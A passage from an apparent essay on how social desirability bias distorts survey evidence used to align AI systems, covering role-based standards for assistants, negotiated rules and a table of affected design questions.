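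Social desirability bias may lead fanatics to exaggerate their views, because their friends approve of those views. In a pilot survey by Althaus, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Some of them may have agreed to show their piety, without wanting anyone to create a hell. Surveys could therefore understate sadism and overstate fanaticism, and nobody has records of either that could be used to measure the error.

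### Rules for a job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. They reject the assumption, which the other positions tend to share, that the system should satisfy people's preferences, whether raw or improved. A bank doesn't set rules for its clerks by surveying how often they feel tempted, and a payment assistant doesn't need to share the farmers' temptations.

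Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It helps people with hard choices without choosing for them, and it may refuse to help them harm others. Preferences are still useful as evidence of what a particular user wants and of what the standard should be. The researchers think much current training already works this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so they apply a standard regardless of what they would enjoy.

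They give the example of an AI that can write copyrighted stories. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy this ability, most may say yes, and adding up those answers would settle the matter in favor of allowing it. But copyright holders could reasonably object, and a negotiated rule might give them a veto.

However, people still have to supply the rules, and they have interests as well as reasons to present themselves well. Alem and colleagues report that one phone company's terms made customers solely responsible for mistaken transfers, and such a company might argue for a rule that gives it no responsibility. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of principles for AI. Companies and private industry had written the largest share. The documents agreed on words such as "fairness" but differed over what the words required.

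Inviting more people also has drawbacks. Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that communities then bear the burden of explaining their values, and that those with weaker institutions may do it less well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the people a harm affects most, partly because they know more about it. But someone speaking for a group at a meeting has a larger audience than someone filling in a form, so preference falsification could be worse at the meeting.

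Researchers can reduce the bias by changing what they ask people to describe. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely a means to something else. Researchers can therefore ask people about choices they made according to their values. People will probably pick their best moments, but that does little harm. A woman who says she returned a lost wallet because she pictured the owner missing the rent has given the researchers a criterion, what the loss means to the owner, even if she exaggerates how often she acts on it.

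Rules for a narrow job are also easier to agree on than a whole morality. Gabriel points out that people can accept the same principle for different reasons. He also discusses the philosopher John Rawls's proposal that people choose principles without knowing which position they will occupy. The farmers were close to that situation, because any of them could have ended up on either side of the rule. In the past year, 29 of the 225 had sent money to the wrong person and 23 had received some by mistake.

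### Which design questions the bias damages

All four positions need some information about people, and the bias affects some kinds of information much more than others.

| Design question | Likely effect of the bias | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much will people sacrifice for a value? | Overstates it | Real choices at several prices |
| How common is cruelty? | Understates it, by an unknown amount | Victims' reports, and records where they exist |
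| Will people keep to a rule? | Overstates it | Trials that record conduct |
| How much do people disagree? | Hides dissent | Public answers compared with private ones |
| How strictly should a system judge a wrong? | May make people stricter with others than with themselves | Questions about both |
| What counts as wrong? | Probably small, unless people are afraid to dissent | Direct questions, asked in private |

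The Dutch charity study shows the problem with following what people say. An assistant that set up standing donations from the median reported gift would give away two-thirds more than people do. Statements that don't mention a price are even less useful. Nearly everyone will say that they value animals, but a developer who has to weigh animal welfare against the cost of food needs to know how much extra people would pay for better welfare.

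Wrongly predicting how many people will follow a rule can also be expensive. If a payment company refunds customers for misdirected transfers and expects 65% of recipients to return the money, it will budget for losses on 35% of those transfers. If only 32% return it, the losses will be almost twice as large.

The bias makes disagreement harder to see because it pulls the answers of everyone who perceives the same norm towards that norm. In the formula above, if people mind violating the norm as much as they mind misreporting, their answers will be half as spread out as their conduct. A developer could mistake this narrower spread for consensus.

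Social desirability bias probably distorts people's judgments about what is wrong less than their reports of what they do, because they can condemn an act without mentioning whether they have done it. If a survey doesn't ask about her own tests, a student who copied has little reason to claim that copying is fine. The evidence is indirect, however, and the caste example shows that the bias can badly distort even these judgments where people are afraid.

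Some design questions belong in several rows. How much a rich person ought to give to charity is a question about a standard, but the answer depends on how much sacrifice people think they can fairly demand. The ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, for instance, reported giving a smaller share of their income than they thought a typical professor should. An assistant could remind its user of the higher figure or plan her budget around the lower one, though even the lower figure is a self-report.
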